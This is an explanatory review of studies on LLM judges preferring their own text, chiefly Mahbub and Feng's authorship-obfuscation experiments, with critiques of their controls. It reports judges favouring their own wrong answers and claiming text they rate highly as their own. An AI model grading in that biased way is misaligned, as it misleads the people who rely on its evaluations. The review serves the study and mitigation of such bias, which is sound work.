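These results are hard to explain by shared standards alone, since the judges came to favour text by models whose standards they had no reason to share. The results also improve on the earlier fine-tuning experiment, because a habit of answering "1" or "2" can't fully explain a change in a ranking of many answers. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that a judge prefers the text it has learned to recognise as its own.

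But training a model to pick Qwen's text from pairs may also teach it to prefer that style, however the question describes the author. A control would train the same judge on the same pairs to answer "Which of these did Qwen write?" If its ranking of Qwen's answers rose just as much, training it to claim the text as its own would have had no additional effect. Even if claiming the text were essential, the result would show what recognition can do after training, but not how much of an ordinary judge's self-preference comes from recognition.

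### Hiding the author

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to weaken models' recognition of their own text. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles and gave a reason for each answer. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed when the order of the answers changed, and looked mainly at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

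The three larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy dropped sharply in these cases. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although that answer was the right one in only 66%. In cases where the judge was wrong, choosing an answer as better correlated at 0.63 with claiming to have written it. The judge could be recognising its own text, or it could be claiming whatever text it rates as good. Roytburg and colleagues found that much of a judge's tendency to vote for its own wrong answers also appears with other models' wrong answers.

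The first way of hiding the author was a small edit, in which another model replaced two words in the judge's reasoning with synonyms. This made judges, especially stronger ones, less likely to recognise their own text. It also made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. In a check of 500 examples, human raters found the original and altered versions equally good. The edits had much less effect on judges who had written neither answer, which is good evidence that judges who had written one were reacting to something particular to their own wording.

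It is less clear that this was recognition. Replacing a word the judge chose with one it didn't choose usually makes the text less predictable to that judge, but changes its predictability less for others. A preference for familiar text would produce the same result. Measuring how each edit changes the judge's perplexity would help, because if familiarity is the cause, edits that leave perplexity unchanged should not affect the preference.

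Accuracy rose in the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, but this is another way of stating the judge's lower preference for its own answers, because in those cases its vote becomes correct whenever it stops choosing its own answer. Testing whether it has become a better judge overall also requires counting the cases where its own answer was right, since a lower preference for that answer would reduce accuracy there.

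Restyling code had a similar effect. The researchers rewrote programs by two Llama models in a different style, and the rewritten programs still passed all the tests. The models then recognised their own code less often and judged more accurately when it was wrong.

In the second method, the judge rewrote its competitor's answer in its own words to remove any difference in style. This should have made recognition harder and made the two answers similarly familiar. Instead, judges identified their original answers as their own more often than before, and preferred their wrong answers more strongly.

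Mahbub and Feng explain this by shared belief. Without style cues, the judge picks the answer whose content it agrees with and labels it as its own. This explanation is close to shared standards, except that the model brings an opinion about the right answer to both tasks. It fits the result better than familiarity or recognition of style. However, a judge that rewrites an answer it thinks is wrong may also weaken its argument, which would have the same effect.

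They then put style and belief in conflict by swapping the reasoning. The judge saw its original option with the competitor's reasoning, and the competitor's option with reasoning the judge had written for it. The three larger models became more likely to abandon their original choice for the competitor's correct option when that option came with their own reasoning. The two smaller models more often stayed with their original, wrong option when it came with the competitor's reasoning.

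Mahbub and Feng attribute the larger models' behaviour to the models recognising their own writing. But larger models also tend to write better arguments, and smaller ones are often compared with models that write better arguments than they do. If every judge picked the option with the better argument, the results would show the same split between larger and smaller models. Having a third model of similar ability write the reasoning for the correct option would show how much of the change depends on the judge having written it.
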